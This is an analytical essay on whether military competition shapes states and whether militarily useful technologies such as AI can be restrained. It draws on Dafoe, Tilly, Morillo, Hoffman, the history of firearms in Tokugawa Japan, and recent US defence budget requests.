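# Military competition, the political and economic order around AI, and whether military technology can be stopped

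## The two claims and the terms they use

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from drafting office documents to guiding attack drones, and governments often describe their efforts to adopt it as a race. Debate about that race relies on two older claims. The first is that rivalry between armed states shapes political and economic institutions more than those institutions shape military power. On this view, states end up with the taxes, industries and political rights that help them compete with other states, and AI will change those institutions again. The second is that nobody can restrain a technology with military value, because some state will adopt it and overtake any state that abstains.

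The first claim is much of what makes the second persuasive. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that technology merely opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His theory, military-economic adaptationism, holds that such competition selects which technologies and institutions survive. If so, abstaining looks futile, because a state that gives up a powerful technology either adopts it later under pressure or loses ground to a state that has it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted a present-day version of the argument from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but doubted much of what Amodei concludes from it.

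The first claim can still be true even if the second is false. The first describes a tendency over centuries, which can have exceptions. The second, in its strong form, covers every technology with military value, so a single clear case of lasting restraint would refute it. Competition also doesn't always favour the state with the most weapons. A weapon may use more resources than it is worth, or provoke rivals into building something worse, and a state under heavy military pressure may then have good military reasons to do without it. Dafoe's main historical example is Japan, whose rulers, by his account, gave up firearms and kept them out for roughly 200 years, until American steamships arrived in 1853 to force the country open. The forced opening supports the first claim, but the two centuries without firearms are a problem for the second, or at least for any version of it that matters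 to a government planning for the next few decades.

The second claim could be true even if the first were false. Companies may develop AI for their customers, and armed forces may then buy it, whether or not war ever shaped institutions such as parliaments and tax offices.

### Military AI

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to choosing and attacking targets. The term "autonomous weapon" is much narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 9 January, the US Department of War (2026), until recently the Department of Defense, issued a strategy memorandum that shows how broad military AI is. One of its seven lead projects tests new ways of fighting with AI-enabled forces and against them. Another develops software agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to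 carrying out a strike. A third, GenAI.mil, is closer to office software than to a weapon and gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models.

The money is most visible in drones. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants roughly $50 billion more to expand autonomous and robotic systems. Of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion would buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion would go to defences against them, $13.5 billion to logistics in contested areas, $4.3 billion to staff and institutional systems, and $4.5 billion to what the Pentagon calls "collaborative autonomy". Much of this need not involve AI, because a person can fly a small drone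 by remote control, and a gun or a jammer can bring one down. Collaborative autonomy, the item most plainly about AI, makes up about a twelfth of the $53.6 billion.

A missile is one product with one purpose, and inspectors can count it. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that the whole economy uses and that keeps improving. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and argues that its largest effects on national power may come indirectly, through economic growth. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia, which lagged. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land surface. A state that stopped all use of AI would lose its benefits to factories, hospitals and laboratories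 as well as its military uses, and so would give up far more than a state that renounced missiles. It could still accept limits on particular military applications.

AI is also dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose technologies. The chemistry that yields fertiliser, for example, also yields explosives. AI is unusual in how little the product has to change between civilian and military customers. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, described plans to run Grok, a commercial language model, on both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth told officials to get the newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release.

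### Security dilemmas and arms races

States can compete over military technology even when none of them wants a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave a classic account of it in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less safe doesn't in itself harm a state, and may even deter the rival. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides poorer or facing a worse kind of war, without changing the balance between them.

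Scharre considers this the right description of military AI. His best illustration comes from Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who asked in 2016 how a military that keeps people in charge should respond if its rivals hand decisions to machines that decide faster, though perhaps worse, than people. Each side may automate only to keep pace, and both may end up with less control over a war than either wanted. Poison gas followed a similar course in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas spurred Germany's interest in it, and gas then added to soldiers' suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

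An arms race is a more specific case in which two or more rivals raise military spending or forces abnormally fast in response to each other. Scharre used a numerical test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, which can reach 20 to 25 percent. Wallace also required that the rivals' growth be simultaneous, that military rivalry rather than domestic politics drive it, and that the rivals have roughly comparable capabilities. The Anglo-German naval competition before 1914 is a standard example. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set no numerical threshold.

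Scharre concluded that AI fails the test on spending. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the total, and in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez he put the share at roughly 1 percent. Wallace's threshold, however, concerns how fast military spending grows, and these figures give only AI's share of the budget. A share of 1 percent shows that AI was not driving the budget as a whole, but it doesn't show whether AI spending was itself growing at an arms-race pace.

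The American figures have since risen sharply. The *Department of War* chapter of the White House's 2027 budget requests $1.5 trillion, an increase of $441 billion, or 44 percent, in one year. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Trump's $1.5 trillion defense budget includes $750 billion for ships, jets*, described this as by far the largest annual increase since the Second World War. ExecutiveGov put the portion for drones and counter-drone technology at more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level. Taken at face value, these figures easily meet Wallace's standard.

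They are requests, however, and $350 billion of the total depended on a special budget bill. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reported in July that senior Republican appropriators had cast doubt on that plan. Without the $350 billion, the increase shrinks to about $91 billion, or 9 percent before inflation. Most of the money is also not for AI. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said about 52 percent of the request would buy munitions, planes, tanks and ships, according to remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio. Lackey, whose employer has a stake in the matter because it sells planning software to the Pentagon, noted that the White House ordered rapid AI adoption in early June and then, on 24 June, sent Congress an emergency request with no dedicated money for AI software. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement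 for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the committee's own recommendation at 3.22 percent of national output, which is substantially below the Cold War average, although the amount is a record after inflation. No American budget can meet Wallace's test alone, because the test requires abnormal growth on both sides and a rivalry that causes it.

Some critics reject the phrase "arms race". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) summarised Heather Roff's argument that it is inaccurate and potentially dangerous; as the journal's editors put it, AI is many technologies, and most of their uses are probably not military. James Lewis argued in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* that people could follow earlier races by counting battleships or missiles, whereas AI competition is mostly a contest between businesses for revenue and market share. There may also be more than one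 contest, since according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress.

On the other side, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial, said that an actual arms race in AI-powered military technology was already under way. Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" in the January memorandum. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how such talk sustains itself. It compares American and Chinese discussion, both official and public, of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025. DeepSeek trained its model on a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China because of US export controls. Officials in Washington took the model's success as grounds for more controls,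 while Chinese state media took it as proof that the blockade had failed. People use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the spending and restrictions as evidence of the race. The paper's account of the rhetoric is persuasive, but it does not show that the rivalry is imaginary, and mistaken beliefs can sustain a security dilemma.

The label has practical effects too. Scharre warned that officials who think they are in a race may cut testing short, as happened with the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 US service members. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth tells the department that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which means an imperfect match between what an AI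 system does and what people intend. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author drew on nuclear history to argue that fears of a race can be overblown and can lead a state to arm in ways that poorly suit its situation.

The evidence fits "technology race", a term Scharre is willing to accept, better than "arms race". States are competing to adopt AI across their whole economies, and they face a security dilemma over its military uses. If Congress funded the 2027 request and China matched it, that would be a reason to reconsider which term fits.

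### Determinism and constructivism

The claim that nobody can stop a useful weapon belongs to a family of views called technological determinism, which hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. Mid-century writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul came close to treating technology as an agent that people serve. Milder versions don't assume this. Technological momentum, for example, is only the view that sunk costs make it hard to change course, as in a country that has already built its cities around the car. Determinists can point to regularities that no individual's decisions seem to explain, such as Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observed that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations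 without noticing, and that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. Public debate about AI also leans toward determinism, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), which cites Senator Bernie Sanders as a politician who treats AI as an outside force acting on people.

Social constructivism, the main opposing view, holds that people and their institutions decide which technologies succeed and what form they take. Its adherents study inventions closely and find rival designs, dead ends and arguments. Early bicycle builders, for example, did not know what the bicycle would end up looking like. Many constructivists also make the political objection that citizens stop asking whether they want a technology if they believe it is coming whatever they do. Dotson (2015) examined how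 people come to hold that belief. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the two camps differ partly because researchers who study single decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find constraint. If he is right, a government may have a real choice about one weapon in one decade even where the long-term trend is hard to change.

### What "stopping" can mean

People who say that nobody can stop a technology seldom say what would count as stopping it. The general term is restraint, which means a decision to delay, limit, abandon or not begin a technology that seems feasible and useful. Restraint can come at several points. With software that would let a drone choose its own targets, a government can slow development, for instance by requiring long trials of each new version. It can forgo development, so that nobody writes the software. It can forgo deployment, so that engineers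 finish and test the software but combat units never receive it. Or it can forgo use, sending the drones to the front with the software installed but ordering commanders to leave it off.

A state that never develops the software starts from nothing if a rival goes ahead. A state that develops it but leaves it off gives up little, since an operator could switch it on in seconds. That also gives a rival little reason to trust a promise to keep it off. A state that slows down loses time, which Hegseth's memorandum treats as most valuable. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

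Success or failure at one point is weak evidence about the others. Attempts to prevent the development of nuclear weapons have failed repeatedly. Ten states have built them, counting South Africa, which later dismantled its own, but no state has exploded one in war since 1945. Views on AI also depend on which point is at issue. Scharre told Rodriguez that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic given the military incentives, but he supports narrower measures, including "circuit breakers" like those that halt trading when a market moves too fast. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. If that forecast holds, states will have given up one use of AI while continuing to develop it.

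## How competition between states selects technologies and institutions

Over the centuries, states have become more alike in how they tax, arm and organise themselves. Dafoe's 2015 paper on technological determinism proposes a mechanism that could explain this while still allowing for the choices that constructivists find. People invent many machines and many ways of organising around them, and selection then determines which ones last. Dafoe calls this idea sociotechnical selectionism and counts constructivism as one version of it, in which users, companies and officials choose what lasts. In another version, military-economic adaptationism, the selection comes from war and trade, which leave fewer options open.

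### Three conditions and three implications

The theory applies where three conditions hold. First, competition is intense and prolonged, since success in a short war, or one that threatens nobody's survival, may depend on little except luck. Second, technology makes new arrangements possible, where an arrangement is equipment together with the organisation that runs it. Railways, for example, did little for an army with no staff to plan the timetables. Third, some arrangements give the states that have them an advantage over rivals.

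Under those conditions, Dafoe expects "differential proliferation", in which advantageous arrangements spread at the expense of others, either because the states that have them grow or because other states copy them. He also expects adaptation, so that surviving institutions suit the demands of competition even if nobody designed them to. Finally, he expects a trait, such as the ability to tax a large population, to increase over the long run if competition keeps rewarding it. But if war favours cavalry in one century and infantry in the next, states may adapt well each time without moving in any lasting direction.

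In this theory, "advantage" means only an advantage over rivals. An arrangement that makes most people poorer or less free can therefore still spread, and a government can adopt it reluctantly.

### Adapting before defeat

Conquest is rare, so competition would change institutions very slowly if it worked only through conquest. But rulers can often see defeat coming. A government may change its technology or institutions because it expects to lose otherwise, or because it has watched another state lose. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the same idea to eyesight, which lets an animal avoid a cliff without having to learn by falling.

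Dafoe's example is British electricity. Before the First World War, Britain generated its power in small local systems, run by town councils and private companies that guarded their independence. The historian Thomas Hughes reported that London had about 65 suppliers using ten different frequencies, so neighbouring systems often could not share power. Many engineers wanted larger, connected stations, but Parliament was reluctant to override the councils. During the war, munitions factories needed more electricity than local stations could supply, and the government pressed neighbouring systems to connect. In 1926 Parliament created a central board to build a national grid.

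Britain was not conquered, but the prospect of losing was enough to weaken a political arrangement that peacetime arguments about cost had barely changed. Still, other countries built large networks for commercial reasons, and Britain might have done the same a decade or two later without a war. The case is better evidence that war sped up the change than that war was necessary.

Vicarious selection also gives human judgement a role in the theory, because officials who copy a winner have to guess which of its habits mattered. After Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1871, for example, the US Army adopted spiked helmets for its dress uniform.

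### Waltz's parallel theory

Structural realism, which Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979, is the theory in international relations closest to Dafoe's. It starts from anarchy, which here means that no government stands above states to protect them. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, credited an earlier realist, Hans Morgenthau, with seeing that people who compete for scarce goods without an arbiter will struggle for power, whether or not they are wicked. He complained that earlier realists traced causes in only one direction, from what people and states do to the outcomes. In his own theory, the situation also affects how states act, because it rewards some conduct and punishes other conduct.

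Waltz predicted that competition leads states to copy their rivals' military practices even when these clash with their own ideals, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which suggest testing this on revolutionary regimes. The Bolsheviks fit the prediction well. When they took power, soldiers were electing their officers, but they ended the elections in 1918 and recruited thousands of the tsar's former officers to fight the civil war. The notes add that the weaker of two rivals should raise its military spending faster, whatever it thinks of the other's intentions.

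Waltz wanted to explain why some patterns, such as alliances against the strongest state, recur across very different centuries, while Dafoe wants to explain why change follows a direction. Dafoe's theory therefore depends on technology to keep supplying new arrangements for competition to select from. Waltz noted in 1979 that few states die, whereas many firms do, so both theories rely heavily on states learning from others' misfortunes.

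### A numerical illustration

An invented example shows how much difference the copying makes. Suppose that states that collect taxes through salaried officials hold a tenth of a region's people and wealth, and states that sell private contractors the right to collect taxes hold the rest. Salaried officials bring in slightly more money for the army, so each decade the first group's holdings grow by 5 percent relative to the second group's. If the first group's share is p and its advantage per decade is s, its share a decade later is p(1 + s)/(1 + ps). In the first decade the share rises from 10 percent to only about 10.4 percent.

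The right-hand column of the table adds imitation. After each decade's gains and losses, states that together hold 5 percent of what the second group has left switch to salaried officials.

| Years elapsed | Share with salaried officials, advantage only | Share with salaried officials, advantage and copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 15% | 54% |
| 200 | 23% | 80% |
| 450 | 50% | 98% |

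Salaried officials take about 450 years to spread to half of the region with the advantage alone, and about 90 with copying as well. If the advantage in the first version passed to the private contractors every other decade, the gains would cancel out and the officials' share would stay near a tenth, however fiercely the states competed. Dafoe therefore expects a trend only where competition keeps rewarding the same trait.

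The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real states. A real state's advantage rarely stays constant for a century, and one lucky victory can outweigh many small ones.

### Firearms in Japan, 1543 to 1873

In 1543 Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm brought matchlock muskets to the Japanese island of Tanegashima. The island's lord bought two and ordered a local swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT). Japan had no effective central government at the time. Regional lords, the daimyo, had been fighting one another for decades, and the stronger ones soon equipped their foot soldiers with muskets. Three warlords in succession, Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, then united the country through conquest and federation. The Tokugawa family ruled as shoguns, or military rulers,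 from 1603 until the 1860s.

The new regime restricted foreign trade and tightly limited the manufacture and ownership of weapons. In Dafoe's reading, peace at home and isolation from abroad had removed the pressure to keep improving firearms, so the rulers could put social order first. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan again faced competition, now from foreign rivals with far better weapons, and within a generation it had dismantled much of its old order to catch up.

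Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, describes this rearmament in his lecture slides as a second introduction of firearms, and it started before Perry. Japanese gunnery experts introduced Western infantry tactics after Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, an example of vicarious selection. In 1855 the shogunate planned to produce 10,000 muskets at an armoury in Edo, now Tokyo, but guns were improving faster than it could make them. In one trial Hoya cites, twenty men fired ten shots each at a large target 400 yards away. They hit it 9 times out of 200 with percussion muskets and 105 times with the newer Minié rifles.

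In an 1865 contest in the Satsuma domain, matchlock experts fired repeatedly at a metal target 200 yards away. They mostly missed, and their hits left only faint marks. An 11-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle then drove his bullets halfway through the metal.

The new rifles also changed who could be a useful soldier. Between 1862 and 1867 the shogunate converted its troops into rifle units, and conscripts made up half of its forces. Satsuma and another reforming domain, Choshu, adopted rifles too, and led the side that defeated the Tokugawa forces in the Boshin War of 1868 and 1869. During the war the new government told the domains to send riflemen and artillery and leave most other troops at home. It abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's special claim to military service.

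This part of the story fits Dafoe's theory well. A technology made a new kind of army possible, that army had an advantage, and rival governments adopted it even though it threatened their own ruling class. Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that the reforms and new weapons helped speed the collapse of the shogunate, which had begun the adaptation. Japan itself adapted and stayed independent.

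### Whether government or guns came first

The evidence on the earlier part of the story is less favourable. Geoffrey Parker defended in detail the familiar account that guns and cannon forced European rulers to build larger armies and new fortresses, and that paying for these produced the modern state. This is hard to test in Europe because guns and governments developed together over centuries. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) uses Japan as a comparison because developed firearms arrived there in a known year, 1543. If guns drove the change, larger armies and stronger governments should have appeared after that date, probably some decades later, since the guns took time to spread.

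Morillo found that in Japan, direct administration and large armies came before the widespread use of guns. By 1491 one early daimyo, Hojo Soun, was administering conquered land directly to pay for his army. Around 1481 another daimyo advised his successors that a sword worth 10,000 cash would not beat a hundred men with spears worth 100 cash each. By the 1540s and 1550s, before guns had spread widely, single domains could field a few tens of thousands of men, a size that even forces drawn from the whole country had rarely reached in the wars of earlier centuries. Muskets mattered little on the battlefield until the early 1560s.

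On this view, strong government made guns useful by making disciplined infantry possible, and guns then reinforced changes already under way. Foot soldiers can stand up to cavalry only if each man trusts his neighbour not to run, and that trust usually comes from drill and experience. Drill requires a government rich enough to gather men and feed them while they train. Once a lord had such an army, he could give some of his bowmen muskets and order them to practise.

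The evidence on timing is good for Japan, although Morillo concedes that figures for armies just after 1477 are scarce. It is weaker for Europe, where he argues by analogy and accepts that guns and government probably stimulated each other. He thinks military competition was crucial in both places, and that Europe kept innovating after 1600 because, unlike Japan, it was never unified.

Morillo's comparison supports Dafoe's claim about competition but challenges his claim about technology. Under military pressure, the daimyo built new institutions while still fighting with spears and bows, which were ancient weapons. The change was political, since the collapse of central authority had left each lord to survive on his own. Dafoe could answer that land surveys and salaried armies are technologies in a broad sense, but under that definition almost any change would satisfy his second condition,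 so it would no longer rule much out.

Morillo also compares three long periods of war between neighbouring states, in ancient China, in Europe from 1450 to 1815, and in Japan. China's wars ended in a durable empire run by scholar-officials, while Europe's led to industrial society and the modern state. If similar competition can have such different outcomes, we can't predict which institutions will win just from knowing that states compete. Competition can also end because one side wins, as in Japan, where the wars left one family in charge.

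### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Japanese historians reject the claim that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made the claim in a 1979 book that is English-speaking readers' main source on the Japanese case. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) reviews the historians' findings. Hideyoshi's "sword hunt" of 1588 did order villagers to surrender their weapons, including guns, but its second article mentioned only swords. The hunt's main purpose was to stop villagers from wearing swords, which marked the wearer as a warrior.

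Village records show that many guns remained. In 1641 villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 2,173 guns. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000, while its warriors had 200. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from surviving rebels, but his replacement returned them in 1639.

Most of these guns were used peacefully. According to Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, people saw them for much of the period as farm tools for frightening or killing animals that damaged crops. In the 1840s, villagers began to treat guns as weapons because they feared masterless samurai and other wanderers. This shift started before Perry arrived and was caused more by disorder at home than by foreign pressure.

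The claim that Japan kept firearms out for two centuries is therefore wrong, and it should not be used as proof that a state can abandon a decisive weapon. The shogunate kept its gunsmiths and its guns, but Morillo describes a virtual halt in the development of military technology and practice, because stability was now in the rulers' interest. Enomoto describes firm limits on the use of guns. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Lords and protesting villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and they seem to have kept to it, with rare exceptions such as Amakusa.

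Those limits on use count as restraint. The halt in development is harder to classify, since a government with no war to fight may have had little reason to buy better guns. Either way, the corrected history fits Dafoe's theory that military innovation slows when competition does. But it gives much less reason to hope that states will give up a useful weapon while their rivals keep it.

### Just-so stories

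Dafoe warns that his kind of theory invites just-so stories, which are plausible but untested explanations of why something exists. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised fellow biologists for assuming that every trait of an organism must be an adaptation and then making up a purpose for it. Historians can make the same mistake with states. For example, they might credit Prussia's victories to its efficient general staff, when its railways, good schools and badly prepared opponents could also explain them.

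Competition between European states may account for Europe's military dominance after industrialisation, but not for the three earlier centuries of expansion it is often used to explain. In many accounts, constant war at home gave Europeans better guns, tactics and states, with which they conquered much of the world. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, objects that the defining features of the military revolution in Europe were absent from early European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Morillo similarly argues that Europe's military dominance over the rest of the world dates from the industrial nineteenth century and that disease did much of the damage in the Americas.

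A researcher can guard against this by saying in advance which trait should spread, then looking for states that lacked it and suffered, and for places where competition was weak. Morillo's study comes close to this, since the two explanations led to opposite predictions about what happened before 1543. Vicarious selection is harder to test. If a government adopts a weapon, a defender of the theory can point to fear of defeat, and if it doesn't, they can say competition wasn't intense enough. Either result fits the theory unless someone measures the intensity of competition separately.

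### Whether military competition is still severe

Dafoe acknowledges two further limits that apply more to the present than to the past. Conquest has declined, and norms now regulate how states compete. He judged in 2015 that military competition had become much less severe than in earlier periods, which would weaken the pressure his theory depends on.

Conquest has become rarer, although it was already less common than many people think. The Economist reported that in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940 perhaps 1 percent of the world's people changed rulers through conquest. It also cited data showing no large conquests from the late 1970s until Russia took Crimea in 2014. Smaller seizures continued throughout. The political scientist Dan Altman collected 175 cases of attempted conquest between 1918 and 2024 for a book summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945,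 states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, while today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid war. Their motives often involve image, domestic politics or the ambitions of officers.

The size of a territorial loss matters for Dafoe's theory because a state that loses a small border area usually keeps its institutions, however badly they performed. Small seizures can therefore continue for decades without eliminating inefficient armies or tax offices.

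Whether this lasts depends on why conquest declined. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, groups the explanations in two. The first is that territory has lost economic value and war has become more costly, especially in the nuclear age. The second is the norm against taking territory by force, together with American leadership, open trade and the spread of democracy. The first group of causes should persist unless the sources of wealth and military power change dramatically, but everything in the second is now under strain. Yet Schultz also finds that old borders are durable. About 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their latest one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, or 7 percent, have an active dispute that has involved military force or threats in that time.

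Fighting between states has nevertheless increased. Uppsala University's conflict data programme counted eight interstate conflicts in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). They include the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel. Using the same data, Rustad (2026) notes in *Conflict trends* that several dormant border disputes have turned violent.

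These counts are only a rough measure of war between states. The programme includes any conflict between states that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, so a brief border clash can count the same as an invasion. There are also far more states than in 1946. Deaths give a different picture because most of them occurred in one war. Uppsala University recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle deaths worldwide.

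Dafoe's judgement still holds if "severe" means that states risk elimination. Even with eight interstate conflicts, the world's nearly 200 states face far less of that risk than the independent domains of sixteenth-century Japan, whose number kept falling. The judgement holds less well if "severe" means that governments fear defeat enough to reorganise themselves. Ukraine is fighting off a large-scale attempt at conquest, and governments far from the front can learn from that war without losing territory. Hegseth's January memorandum on military AI is an attempt to adapt before any defeat. The pressure behind it is real, but its advice could be wrong, because nobody has yet fought the war it prepares for.

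## Whether war made states

The best-known account of how competition changed institutions comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". He argued that preparing for war built the taxes, offices and bargains of the modern state. His theory is about Western Europe, mostly after 1500, so it is much narrower than Dafoe's. It is also more specific about the steps, which makes it easier to check.

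### Tilly's cycle

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. In his account, rulers built states without setting out to. A lord fights his neighbours and needs soldiers, food and money. He can seize what he needs or borrow it, but in the long run he has to tax. For that he needs officials to assess and collect taxes and keep accounts. These officials also strengthen him against the great families at home, who have their own castles and armed followers. Once he has disarmed those families he can collect more, and with more money he can fight a larger war.

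French borrowing shows how the costs grew. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from Parisian merchants at 12.5 percent interest to continue his war against the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the national debt was 300 million francs, and when Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes rarely returned to their old level after a war. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live off the royal estates and to levy taxes only for war. Britain's wars against Napoleon raised its taxes from 15 percent of national income to 24 percent.

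Taxpayers could demand something in return. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, and these limited what later rulers could do. Lenders had leverage too, because they could withhold credit. Tilly thought these struggles helped put European armies under civilian control. Many states that gained independence in the twentieth century instead got their weapons and training from abroad, so their officers had less need to bargain with taxpayers and could seize power more easily.

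The theory doesn't predict that more war always means more government. Prussia had few people and little trade to tax, so it needed an immense bureaucracy to match its neighbours' armies. England and Holland could cheaply tax goods passing through their ports, and they fought major wars with far fewer tax officials. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva similarly objects to reading Tilly's 1990 book on the subject as "more war, more state".

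Tilly also gave weapons a smaller role than did the economic historian Richard Bean, who had argued that better cannon in the fifteenth century produced large, centralised states. Tilly replied that artillery sieges became normal only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, too late to explain the change, and that new fortifications soon reduced the cannon's advantage. His objection resembles Morillo's finding that in Japan stronger government came before guns. But Tilly offered his essay as an argument to be tested, with "no evidence worthy of the name", and most of the testing came later.

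### Why European rulers kept investing in gunpowder

Rulers fought each other in many parts of the world, so war alone can't explain why Europe pulled ahead in military technology. Gunpowder came from China, and armies throughout Eurasia used it expertly, yet by the 1700s Europeans dominated gunpowder technology. Philip Hoffman explained this in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) with a tournament model, in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and the loser doesn't recover what he spent.

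In a simple version, two rulers compete for a prize P, such as a province. Each ruler pays a fixed cost to have an army at all and then decides how much further effort to make. His chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. Each unit of effort also harms him politically, and the harm is greater if his nobles resist taxation. If the harm per unit is c for him and d for his rival, his best choice is an effort of Pd/(c + d)².

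Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs either ruler 1. Each makes 25 units of effort and wins half the time, so each expects to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost of setting up an army. If the second ruler's cost per unit rises to 4, his effort falls to 4 units and his rival's to 16. He then wins a fifth of the time and expects to gain 4. If the fixed cost is higher than that, he won't compete, and his rival then has little reason to spend heavily either.

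Hoffman adds learning by doing, meaning that rulers discover better weapons and tactics by using the ones they have. Technology therefore improves fastest where rulers are closely matched, value victory highly and can raise money without much resistance. They must also fight wars in which gunpowder is useful. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) cites Hoffman for the point that Ming China and the Ottoman Empire faced nomads, against whom gunpowder was much less effective. The model also predicts slow progress in Japan after unification, since no rival remained.

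The model changes Tilly's account by making a ruler's decision to fight depend partly on how politically difficult it is for him to raise money. That difficulty depends partly on the institutions that already exist.

### Two studies of the Seshat databank

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, and his colleagues looked well beyond Europe to test which came first. They used Seshat, a databank in which researchers and historians record features of past societies in a standard form.

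Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, analysed 373 societies in 35 regions at intervals of a century, from as early as 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured complexity in three ways. Scale combines a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in its army, administration and settlements. Specialised government is how many of 11 features it has, such as full-time officials, courts and a formal legal code.

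They then tested 17 possible causes from competing theories, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, religion and war, in more than 100,000 combinations. They scored each combination with a statistic that penalised extra predictors unless they improved the fit enough. Four predictors stood out. For each, the table gives the probability of seeing a link at least as strong if the predictor had no effect.

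| Predictor | Scale | Hierarchy | Specialised government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Range of military technology | above 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Farm productivity | below 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Time since farming became common | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.05 |

Iron and cavalry had a large and statistically clear effect on the scale of societies. The paper's equation for scale implies that a society that acquires both will be slightly more than twice as large a century later as it would otherwise have been. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of around 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. But the first large state typically appeared two thousand years after farming, and 23 percent of the world regions where farming was common by 500 BCE had no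 large state before 1500 CE.

Theories that explain the state by the services it provides did badly. Turchin and colleagues compared their best models with alternatives that combined farming with public works, trade or record-keeping instead of war. These alternatives scored 23 to 63 points worse, and a gap of 10 points means the worse model has essentially no support.

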